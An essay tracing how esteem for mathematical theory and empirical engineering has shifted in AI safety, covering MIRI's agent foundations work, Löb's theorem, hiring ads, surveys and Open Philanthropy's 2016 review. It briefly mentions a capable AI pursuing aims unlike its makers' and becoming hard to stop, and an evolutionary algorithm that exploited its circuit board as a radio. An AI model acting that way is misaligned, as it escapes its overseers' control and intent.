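# The Changing Prestige of Theory and Engineering in AI Safety

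## Theory, engineering and prestige: the terms and the evidence

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. A capable system whose aims differ from its makers' could make and carry out its own plans, and the more capable it is, the harder it would be to stop. The field is young and was tiny for a long time. In 2022, about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-run future), according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours.

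Ideas about who should work on AI safety have changed. In the early 2010s, the technical work that the field most admired was mathematics about idealised reasoning agents, and the natural recruit was a gifted mathematician. Over the following decade, AI companies and training programmes began to recruit engineers who could run experiments on real models. This hiring is easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether admiration also shifted, and doing so requires some definitions first.

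### Two kinds of work and three jobs

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on how an idealised reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and trust its own successors. Its main home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. A researcher might spend a day trying to prove that an agent about to build a smarter replacement for itself can have good grounds for relying on the replacement's conclusions without rechecking each one. She might define "good grounds", attempt the proof, and then find that its third step assumes what it should establish.

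Empirical alignment research runs experiments on trained models to test ways of making AI systems behave as intended. For example, a researcher might test whether a chatbot that has learned to admit ignorance about history will also admit it about medicine. The researcher writes a script that asks the model a thousand medical questions before and after the training, notices that the scoring code counts "I'm not certain, but" as a confident answer, fixes the code, and reruns the experiment.

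Plenty of work falls between these. 80,000 Hours treats theory and experiment as two ends of a spectrum, and some theorists who have little to do with agent foundations prove theorems about the neural networks that companies train. One alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, did both theory and experiment. Its recruiting notice from about 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*, lists both comparing ways to break the alignment problem into parts and building tools for looking inside language models. The team acknowledged that judging ideas by abstract argument let it move faster but gave it less useful feedback from reality.

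The job titles follow a different division. A software engineer builds and maintains programs. For this job, DeepMind wanted people who could write fast code and work in large shared codebases, and it did not expect machine-learning experience. A research engineer builds and runs the software, training and experiments that machine-learning research depends on. A research scientist chooses and leads the research questions, and usually has a doctorate and a record of papers. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short guide to the industry's job titles, gives roughly this division but adds that on some teams there is no difference. DeepMind's recruiters called the boundaries "blurry" and pointed to a recent paper with a research engineer as last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior person on the project.

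The contrast between theory and experiment is different from the contrast between scientist and engineer. A field could come to admire experiments above theorems and still rank the scientist who designs an experiment far above the engineer who gets it to run. 80,000 Hours thinks that leading research, even empirical research, requires less programming and more research taste, meaning the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Prestige could therefore shift in two ways, and evidence for one shift is only weak evidence for the other.

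### What prestige is, and four things near it

Prestige here means the esteem and deference that a community gives to a kind of work. The anthropological literature mostly concerns individuals. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, describe prestige as status that people freely confer on those they think skilled, in contrast to dominance, which rests on coercion. In their model, the weight that one person gives to another when deciding whom to copy is

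w = (1 + P)^s × e^(−dD)

where P is the prestige the other person has built up from past copying, D is the distance between the two people, d is how much distance matters, and s is sensitivity to prestige. When s is above 1, each additional bit of prestige attracts more deference than the last.

To measure s, they then had eight hundred people, in groups of ten, judge whether a screen held more blue or more yellow dots. In most rounds, participants also picked a group member to copy. They could see how often others had copied each member, and how accurate each had been over the last one, three, five or ten rounds. The estimate of s was 2.76, which in the model means that doubling (1 + P) multiplies a person's influence nearly sevenfold. When participants could see only one past round, they weighted prestige 3.35 times as heavily as accuracy. When they could see ten, the figure fell to 0.40.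 In the one-round groups, prestige was at best weakly related to people's actual skill at the task.

Alignment research looks much more like the one-round condition than the ten-round one. Nobody can score a research agenda on whether it will keep a future system safe until that system exists. Experiments on current models do yield scores, but for a nearer and possibly different problem. If the result carries over, we would expect people in the field to rely heavily on reputation, and reputation to be a poor guide. It is far from certain that it does, because the participants were paid strangers counting dots, not a research community, and the experiment ranked people rather than kinds of work. The result is still a reason to be suspicious of rankings in AI safety, whether they favor theory or engineering.

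Skills in equal demand can differ in prestige. In 2017 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and provides much of AI safety's funding. Operations (budgets, payroll, hiring, offices) and machine-learning expertise tied at 23 in the leaders' tally of the skills they needed. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Operations management* warns that operations staff get less recognition than researchers, and quotes Malo Bourgon of MIRI complaining that people see the job as "a little bit second-tier".

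Pay is also a poor measure of prestige. Median compensation for a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area was $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, and a safety nonprofit recruiting there has to offer close to that regardless of how much its researchers respect engineers.

The power to set direction is different from status. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* defines status as the respect and admiration a person has in others' eyes, and power as control over valued resources. Its examples are a well-known academic with little say over policy and a political adviser who has a great deal of say but is unknown to the public. An engineer who decides which safety experiments run on a company's computers could, like the adviser, have power without much status.

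Someone can recognise a researcher's prestige and still doubt that the research is useful. People in the field most often confuse prestige with usefulness, understandably, since they would like to admire what works. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Paul Christiano "the single most respected alignment researcher in most circles". Christiano had led the alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, before turning to more mathematical research. The essay then expresses doubt about that research, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and not from sophisticated theory. It is therefore evidence of respect for Christiano but not for mathematics.

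### What a job advertisement can prove

In February 2025 Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's safety team, advertised for staff in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. He wrote that "by far our biggest resource bottleneck is people" and that the first batch of hiring would favour engineers, with a more even split later in the year. For increases of up to 25%, he expected adding people to have about ten times the impact of adding the same percentage of computing power.

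This is about the strongest evidence of scarcity an advertisement can provide, but it is not evidence of esteem. A hospital can be desperate for porters, for example, and still hold surgeons in higher esteem.

Another passage in the same advertisement comes closer to showing that engineers are esteemed. Shah wrote that he would rather the team executed well on "roofshots", meaning fairly obvious work that brings significant safety benefits, than aimed for research breakthroughs. That standard favours good engineers over a lone theorist hoping for a deep insight. But it is one manager's opinion about what is useful, in a document he wrote to attract applicants. Showing esteem would require evidence of how colleagues behave, such as whether scientists defer to engineers about which experiment to run, or whether people who could do either job choose engineering when it pays no more.

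### The evidence that exists

Evidence of that kind is scarce, so a history of prestige in AI safety has to rely on proxies, each of which can mislead in a different way.

Stated hiring bars are the skills or record that an employer says applicants must show. In July 2026 Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and three years in software or machine learning. These requirements establish who may apply, but a modest formal bar might reflect respect for practical skill, a shortage of candidates, or the company's standard wording, and the company selects mostly through interviews.

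Job titles alone are weak evidence of how a company sorts its staff. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they thought of the role on that same DeepMind team as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. Google was meanwhile advertising a post on the team as "Research Engineer". Adopting a single title also may not change who leads projects. In *DeepMind doesn’t hire people without PhDs as research scientists*, an online exchange about the company's practices, one participant argued that people with doctorates would still end up leading most projects, because they usually have more research experience.

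Grants show what a small number of people thought worth funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's own main backer), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Grants can also mislead as evidence of prestige, because funders in this field like neglected causes and may support a line of research precisely because few people admire it.

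Places on training programmes reflect what mentors are willing to supervise, and applications reflect what newcomers want. At MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to its co-director Ryan Kidd in the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd also described a pivot from theoretical to empirical mentors. A critic in the same discussion replied that the applicants were following the industry's machine-learning jobs, which he called among the most prestigious and most highly paid in the world. He may well be right, but if those jobs offer both prestige and high pay, application numbers can't show which one attracts applicants.

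The last kind of evidence, participants' testimony, is the only one that is directly about esteem. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd claims that a "status gradient" in AI safety favours researchers and prolific writers over people who found organisations, and that the community's culture rewards "lone genius" technical contributions. He calls these hot takes and acknowledges that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. Another insider, commenting on the post the same month, thought that founding an organisation was "already pretty high status". Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, when it dates from the time it describes, and when hiring and funding patterns support it.

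A survey would be better evidence than any of this. Sociologists measure the prestige of occupations by asking people to rate the general standing of each job, and they have done so for hundreds of jobs. No one seems to have asked alignment researchers that question, so there is no survey data on how prestige in the field has changed.

The closest available evidence is one survey, taken at a single point in time. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers which research directions they found promising. Evaluations of models and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside them) came first, then other practical methods for aligning current kinds of model, then plans to have AI do the alignment work, with theory last. Finding a direction promising is not the same as giving it prestige, but respondents also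 predicted what the community as a whole thought, and their predictions were accurate. They shared a ranking and knew that others shared it, which is at least some evidence of a prestige order. Recruitment ran almost entirely through one web forum, however, and none of the respondents who named their employer named MIRI.

Other surveys cover related topics. *Expert Survey* (2025) asks experts to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though differing definitions may account for part of the rise. These figures concern safety as a whole, not theorists or engineers.

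### Two audiences

Prestige is always relative to a community, and two communities mattered for most of this history. One was the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well and, from early on, in the dangers of AI. It gathered around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The other was academic machine learning, with its doctorates, conferences and peer review.

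Academics and alignment researchers did not think much of each other. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Both remarks are about alignment as a whole, but some of the objections are specifically about theory. The unsubstantiated claims that Transformer finds on LessWrong include that AIs will be "rational agents" and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Both ideas are important to agent foundations.

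The rationalists had their own ways of conferring standing. To join the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. A theorist could therefore rank near the top of one community while being barely known or little respected in the other.

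Academic opinion of alignment has since become somewhat more favorable. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on.

Any change in prestige is harder to interpret because there are two audiences. Suppose every rationalist kept the same opinion of mathematics from 2013 onwards, while a few thousand people trained in machine learning, who favoured experiment more, joined the field. The average opinion would shift towards experiment even though nobody had changed their mind.

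### The deep-learning turn

The newcomers came because of changes in AI itself. The deep-learning turn is the growing acceptance, from the mid-2010s on, that advanced AI would come from large trained neural networks. When DeepMind started in 2010, this was a minority view, and according to Shah, being visibly associated with AI safety clearly hurt one's prospects. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and by then DeepMind had a safety team.

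Language models followed, built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. OpenAI used it to build the first GPT in 2018, when a handful of graphics chips was enough to train a language model. GPT-3, in 2020, used the same approach at a far larger scale and could attempt many tasks from a few written examples. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, the safety-focused company that makes the Claude models. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips and a dedicated team of expensive engineers, according to the publication Transformer.

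In 2013, alignment researchers who wanted to experiment on the kind of AI that worried the field had very little to work with. By 2020, a model could answer questions in plain English, and finding out why it answered as it did required people who could write and run the code.

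## The years when mathematics ranked first: MIRI, 2013 to 2016

### Before the mathematicians

In 2003, ten years before MIRI made theorems its main work, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was looking for programmers. He planned to build a seed AI, a program that can repeatedly improve its own code, using the intelligence gained from each improvement to make the next. His web page "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" described the people he would need.

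In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was asking machine-learning researchers about AI risk, quoted several passages about the qualifications needed for the work. The main requirement was "programming ability, experience, and sustained reliable output", and the programming would probably be in Java. Some cognitive science might help, but Yudkowsky joked that a doctorate in AI might be worse than useless.

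Even here programming did not quite come first. These jobs were for "nongeniuses" and consisted of tasks that Yudkowsky could separate from the deep problems of AI. He expected few openings and very tight competition. A great hacker ranked high in this scheme, but below anyone who could handle the deep problems. The title suggests that such a person would also be a programmer.

By 2005 the aspirants had their own mailing list, "seedaiwannabees". In *Fwd*, Justin Corwin (2005) moved one of its discussions of AI design to a larger list. In that discussion, a member, Michael Wilson, doubted that a big team of implementers would be worth much.

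Yudkowsky had become less enthusiastic about writing code by 2008. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, published that year, he complained that nearly everyone trying to build a general AI was rushing to write programs, when they should have been looking for a theory precise enough to let an AI rewrite itself safely. He was harshest about the "completely hopeless ordinary programmers" who turned up on mailing lists with a plan. But the people he admired had also built things. They included John McCarthy, a founder of AI, and Peter Norvig, Google's research director. He was ranking people by intellectual ability, and he took impatience to code as a sign that someone had less of it.

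About a year later a LessWrong commenter asked Yudkowsky why he did not recruit from Google or Intel. He replied that such people were not "high-end enough", and that he wanted stars of the mathematics and programming olympiads. He thought writing code was easy compared with knowing which code to write. But in the same discussion he ranked writing up his own mathematics below finishing a book on rationality. Theory had already become the priority by 2011, when Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, told an interviewer that he needed at least a year to study mathematics, citing "a sense of inadequacy".

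### The turn to research

The institute itself was doing little research. When GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed its staff, they described part of their work as evangelism, which meant getting people interested and laying the groundwork for a future team to build Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI that is reliably good for humanity. They ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and a fellows programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, more than the president or the chief operating officer. This may mean the institute valued his work most, although he was also its founder.

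In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, from June 2012, the institute made a future Friendly AI team a key part of its strategy but conceded that hosting one might turn out to be the wrong path. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, from about the same time, contains a plan to recruit by sponsoring the International Math Olympiad and the programming contest TopCoder High School, and by arranging conversations between promising contestants and mathematicians who already cared about AI risk. The institute also planned to write up its open problems so attractively that even people unworried by AI would want to solve them.

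The plan still put programmers and mathematicians on an equal footing. Its new element was an attempt to make readers admire the problems themselves, whether or not they accepted the reason for working on them. This was closer to a bid for prestige than an ordinary job advertisement is.

After giving up the Summit, the institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and put its main effort into technical research. Much of this happened at workshops, where visiting mathematicians spent several days working together on its problems. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), for example, MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, reported that Paul Christiano was still developing a result from the November 2012 workshop, had just lectured on it at Harvard, and was preparing a journal article. The result concerned how a system of reasoning could assign probabilities to statements about its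 own probabilities.

Holden Karnofsky, who was considering whether to fund MIRI, asked whether work like this was likely to affect how AI turned out, and whether MIRI was trying to attract the right people. He thought MIRI aimed both to do useful research and to draw people in. If he was right, MIRI's taste for elegant mathematics is harder to interpret, because some of the problems may have appealed to MIRI partly because they would attract people.

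### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Muehlhauser explained the reasoning behind the new programme late in 2013, in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. He began with causation. For centuries philosophers argued about how anyone could learn what causes what, and some held that only experiments could show this. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observation alone is sometimes enough. Engineers then turned the mathematics into software that can find causal relations in a data set within seconds.

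A small example illustrates the middle step. Suppose rain and the use of a garden sprinkler are unrelated over the year as a whole. On days when the grass is wet, however, they are related, because if it did not rain, the sprinkler was probably on. Wet grass therefore cannot be a cause of the other two or a link in a chain between them, since either would have made them related over the whole year. Barring a coincidence in the numbers, the influence must run towards the grass, and this can be inferred from observation alone, without experimenting with the sprinkler.

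Muehlhauser then placed each part of the Friendly AI problem along the same route. Most of it was still philosophy, such as the wish for an AI that would stay benevolent while rewriting itself, but some pieces had become mathematics. He added that MIRI had formalised toy versions of self-modification to gain insight, and did not regard even those small pieces as solved.

Finally, Muehlhauser argued that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Some sophisticated thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of induction. Muehlhauser held that it falls short for subtle reasons, and that a similar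 oversight could be fatal in the first self-improving AI.

Most of this argument concerns the order of work, and mathematics can come first without being the scarcer skill. Builders lay foundations before roofs, but roofers may still be harder to find. Only the last step is about scarcity, and the scarce skill it identifies is translation, the ability to see what a formula has failed to capture. A brilliant solver of well-posed problems might lack this ability, while a good philosopher might have it. The claim about scarcity also rests on very few cases.

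The history of causation also fits the scheme only loosely. Pearl trained as an electrical engineer. A commenter under Muehlhauser's essay pointed out that Sewall Wright, a biologist with a practical problem, had formalised and solved a simpler version of the causation problem, and belonged with both the mathematicians and the engineers. People with practical aims supplied much of the mathematics. The argument therefore gave a small institute a fair reason to look for people who could formalise vague questions, but only a weak reason to think that engineers had nothing to add until the theory was finished. MIRI itself sought engineers in 2018, when its theory was far from finished.

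### An agent that cannot trust its successor

A typical problem was how an AI could trust a smarter successor that it builds. One bad choice in a long line of successors could leave the final system pursuing a quite different goal from the first. A cautious designer might require the AI to prove that a successor will serve the same goal before building it. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this requirement in 2013 and found that a theorem Martin Löb had proved in 1955 was an obstacle.

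Let T be a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The notation is as follows:

- P is any statement that T can express.
- T ⊢ P means that T proves P.
- □P is the statement, inside T, that a proof of P in T exists.
- The arrow → means "if ... then".

Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

The statement □P → P means that if T can prove P, then P is true, so it expresses self-trust. A sensible reasoner would like to accept this statement for every P, including those it has not yet examined. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P.

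The short proof uses Kurt Gödel's technique for making formal statements refer to themselves. The technique gives a statement L that is equivalent, in T, to □L → P, which means "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves □L → P, since that is what L amounts to. T also proves □L, because a proof that exists is something T can check. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ (□L → □P).
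2. By assumption T ⊢ (□P → P). Joining this to step 1 gives T ⊢ (□L → P).
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give T ⊢ P.

When P is "0 = 1", a system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can even prove that it is consistent.

Suppose a parent agent and its planned successor both reason in T, and each acts only if it has proved that the action will achieve the goal. For any action b, let P_b be the statement "if the successor does b, the goal will be achieved". The parent has read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will do b only if □P_b holds. But the parent needs P_b itself. To infer P_b from □P_b, it must prove □P_b → P_b, and by Löb's theorem it can do that only if it can already prove P_b directly.

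The parent can approve the successor only by working through every action the successor might take. If the successor had already found a thousand-page proof that some action was safe, the parent could check it. But the parent has to decide before such proofs exist, and if it could foresee them all, it would have little use for a smarter successor. So it can't approve the successor, even though both follow the same rule.

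One way around this problem is for the successor to reason in a weaker system that T can prove sound. But each later successor needs a still weaker system, and an ordinary series of such systems eventually runs out. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, found an endless descending sequence of sound systems, which her colleagues considered a more elegant but still partial solution.

An agent can also fail by trusting its successor too much. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, at any time it likes. It reasons that it can wait, because its successor will make sure that someone presses the button. The successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

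Löb's theorem also helped with a different problem, cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that reasoners who know they think alike should cooperate even where, under ordinary game theory, each should betray the other. He called this superrationality. Participants in MIRI's workshops formalized the idea using two programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If P, the statement that both cooperate, is provable, then each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. The programs can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem they can prove P, and they cooperate without having communicated.

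This work appealed to mathematicians because the questions were new and a clever outsider could quickly learn enough to work on them. The questions also didn't require computers, so a software engineer could understand all of the work and still have nothing to build.

### What MIRI asked of newcomers

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the official case for such work. They argued that even extensive testing would never be enough for a system smarter than its makers. Their example was an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm's design instead used parts of the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant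 would never have revealed this.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the tree of all possible moves and work backwards from the end of the game. The full tree is far too large for any computer to search, but programmers need the idea before they can explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein granted that applications had come before theory in many fields, and claimed only that some theory must come first where mistakes can kill people.

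They also explained their choice of problems. They wanted questions that people could already make progress on, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI. They considered program verification, which means proving that software does what its specification requires, "absolutely crucial", but left it out because it already had an active research community. The agenda is a poor guide to what MIRI admired, because it included only neglected problems.

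Nate Soares, who compiled the research guide that MIRI published in late 2014, was blunter about who could help. He wrote that the current work was "primarily in mathematics" and not, as many people expected, in software engineering or machine learning. He advised newcomers to start with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then go on to MIRI's own papers, and he listed type theory, category theory and topology as useful extras. Researchers could assume unlimited (though finite) computing power in their solutions, in the hope of learning which questions a practical design would have to answer.

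Soares also described perhaps the shortest route to a job, which did not include a doctorate. A reader should study the material, attend a few local workshops, then go to one or two of MIRI's own and show that he or she could contribute to the newest research. Yudkowsky had been just as casual about credentials in 2003, but the skill that candidates had to display had changed.

Soares came to MIRI by much the same route. At the start of 2014 he was a software engineer at Google, and MIRI had just invited him to become a research associate. He kept his job at first because he was not sure he could do more good by research than by donating part of his salary. He also wrote that he was far behind people who were "just as driven and far more knowledgable". About a year later he was a full-time researcher at MIRI and had worked on twelve papers, nine of them as main author.

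Also in 2014, LessWrong users discussed what to call a forum for this kind of research. One of them, a mathematician of the sort MIRI hoped to attract, wrote that the word "engineering" would put him off. He volunteered this as a matter of taste, with no job or grant at stake.

One LessWrong commenter complained that MIRI had little interest in people who were good at actual computer science or AI. He thought this might explain why MIRI spent so much time on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learning agent that no real computer could run. He imagined the builders of a dangerous AI asking MIRI for safety features and learning that it had none that would work on a finite machine.

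A defender replied that the people who worked with MIRI came from a mix of backgrounds, and that MIRI used "mathematics" to mean precision. He added that anyone who could not solve a problem with infinite computing power had no hope of solving it with less. That holds only if the infinite version is the same problem made easier. The critic correctly answered that the best existing AI systems were not scaled-down versions of systems designed for infinite computing power.

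### How high mathematics stood

The agenda and the guide, like job advertisements, are mainly evidence of what MIRI needed. The remark about the forum's name does concern esteem, but it is the opinion of one mathematician, who is not a neutral judge of the field. The complaint about computer scientists shows that outsiders could see MIRI's preference and that some readers of LessWrong did not share it.

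Soares's move is better evidence, because he could do either job and gave up a Google salary to work on theorems. He also publicly deferred at the time to people who knew more mathematics, even though this somewhat hurt his own standing. His motives make the case less clear, since he wanted to reduce the risk from AI and may have thought theory was the most useful thing he could do. He was also only one person, and an unusually determined one.

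Mathematical theory was probably the technical work on AI safety that LessWrong's readers admired most in these years. The evidence does not support as strong a claim about the wider world. One machine-learning researcher whom Kaufman met in 2017 thought the seed-AI page was clearly the work of a crank, and had a low opinion of everything connected with Yudkowsky. Outside experts first reviewed MIRI's papers for a major funder in 2016.

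Theory had little competition for esteem even on LessWrong, where readers seldom had an alignment experimenter to admire. Its strongest competition may have been essays. Yudkowsky owed his reputation there to hundreds of blog posts, which far more people had read than had followed a proof of Löb's theorem.

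## A funder reviews agent foundations, 2016 and 2017

### The argument of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 five people met to argue about what MIRI should be doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, then one of GiveWell's chief executives, had called the meeting because he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei kept criticising MIRI's strategy among themselves without really knowing the reasons for it. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a biophysicist there who later co-founded Anthropic. All five approved a list of their disagreements, which MIRI (2014) published with an edited transcript.

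Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to do the work itself. He said civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could map the theoretical questions, and raise the money to pay them. He had little hope of handing a question to universities until MIRI had stated it so precisely that it was half solved. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it.

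Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for a small team. In the transcript that MIRI released, he argued that it "needs to become a field like string theory". He wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would listen. He also expected better AI tools to make the hard philosophical problems easier later. Yudkowsky replied that he would be keener on a large public field if he could see how everyone might know how to build a safe AI five years after nobody knew how to build any general AI.

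They also disagreed about which skills the work required and how AI would be built. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and thought logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished deep belief networks, a newer kind that he considered more transparent, from other neural networks. Steinhardt answered that this was just new branding.

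Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were frank about the appeal of mathematics. Muehlhauser moved MIRI into technical research partly because it attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did and had more success with academics. Yudkowsky said that the obstacle from Löb's theorem might never arise in a real AI. He valued it because it was crisp enough for other people to work on, and he was puzzled that he had such trouble explaining this. Outsiders could easily have assumed that MIRI's best-known problem was the one it thought most dangerous.

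A few months later, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's difficulty with other researchers might be more cultural than intellectual, according to MIRI's (2014) summary of their conversation. Steinhardt said he would introduce the subject by talking about badly engineered systems and unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, but some people were not excited about it.

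### Five results and twelve readers

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint venture of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and was deciding whether to fund MIRI. He, Steinhardt and Amodei all took part in the assessment. Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to judge, because few people outside it had the right background, and so set up an elaborate review. MIRI sent in five pieces of work from the previous eighteen months, all on its agent foundations agenda:

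- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about trusting a successor. They wrote software that lets a formal system reason about a program that checks proofs about another such program, and so on to any chosen depth. Each extra layer requires a stronger assumption about how large infinite sets can be.
- "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
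- "Inductive Coherence" offered a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" concerned predicting the results of computations when the answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive.
- The last was logical induction, which nobody had yet written up.

Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured work by MIRI's newer staff, rather than simply MIRI's best work, so that it could judge what an extra hire would add. This also kept out older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, which mattered because he was now one of the four technical advisers. The other three were Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain.

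Two advisers read each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also hired eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, to judge the technical quality. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's work on AI risk, and only they assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might matter. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

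### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the funder might support. It called the judgement about potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a well-executed version of the research could be quite valuable. But the advisers generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) within 20 years.

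The readers found the work's progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought the amount of reviewed work was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years, and that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly, and found gaps in the proof. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" accepted the theorems but could not see why anyone would want those properties, and noted that the running time was doubly exponential. This reviewer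 had glanced at a few of MIRI's other papers and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, because few people have both a command of metamathematics and the skill to implement it in software. The one paper that clearly impressed an outside expert was also the one whose authors had built something. The reviewer noted, however, that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

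Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. It was unsure of its verdict, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. It also hoped that MIRI would draw more technical people into the field, and wanted to pay for the considerable time that MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

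Despite the criticism, this was the largest grant MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have argued for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the figure that would best signal its attitude. The amount was close to what it expected to give good academics, though not the very best. It said MIRI's research alone did not merit that much.

### Logical induction

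The result that only two people had assessed turned out to matter most. Nobody has computed the digit of π in decimal place 10^100, so a probability of one in ten seems right for the claim that it is a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what he knows. Such a reasoner must assign the claim a probability of 0 or 1.

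A better theory would make the probabilities for the ten possible digits add up to 1 and also learn from the frequency of 7s among the digits already known. "Inductive Coherence" dealt with logical relations of the first sort, and "Asymptotic Convergence" with learning from patterns. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that neither result was especially compelling alone, but that it was surprising that the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible.

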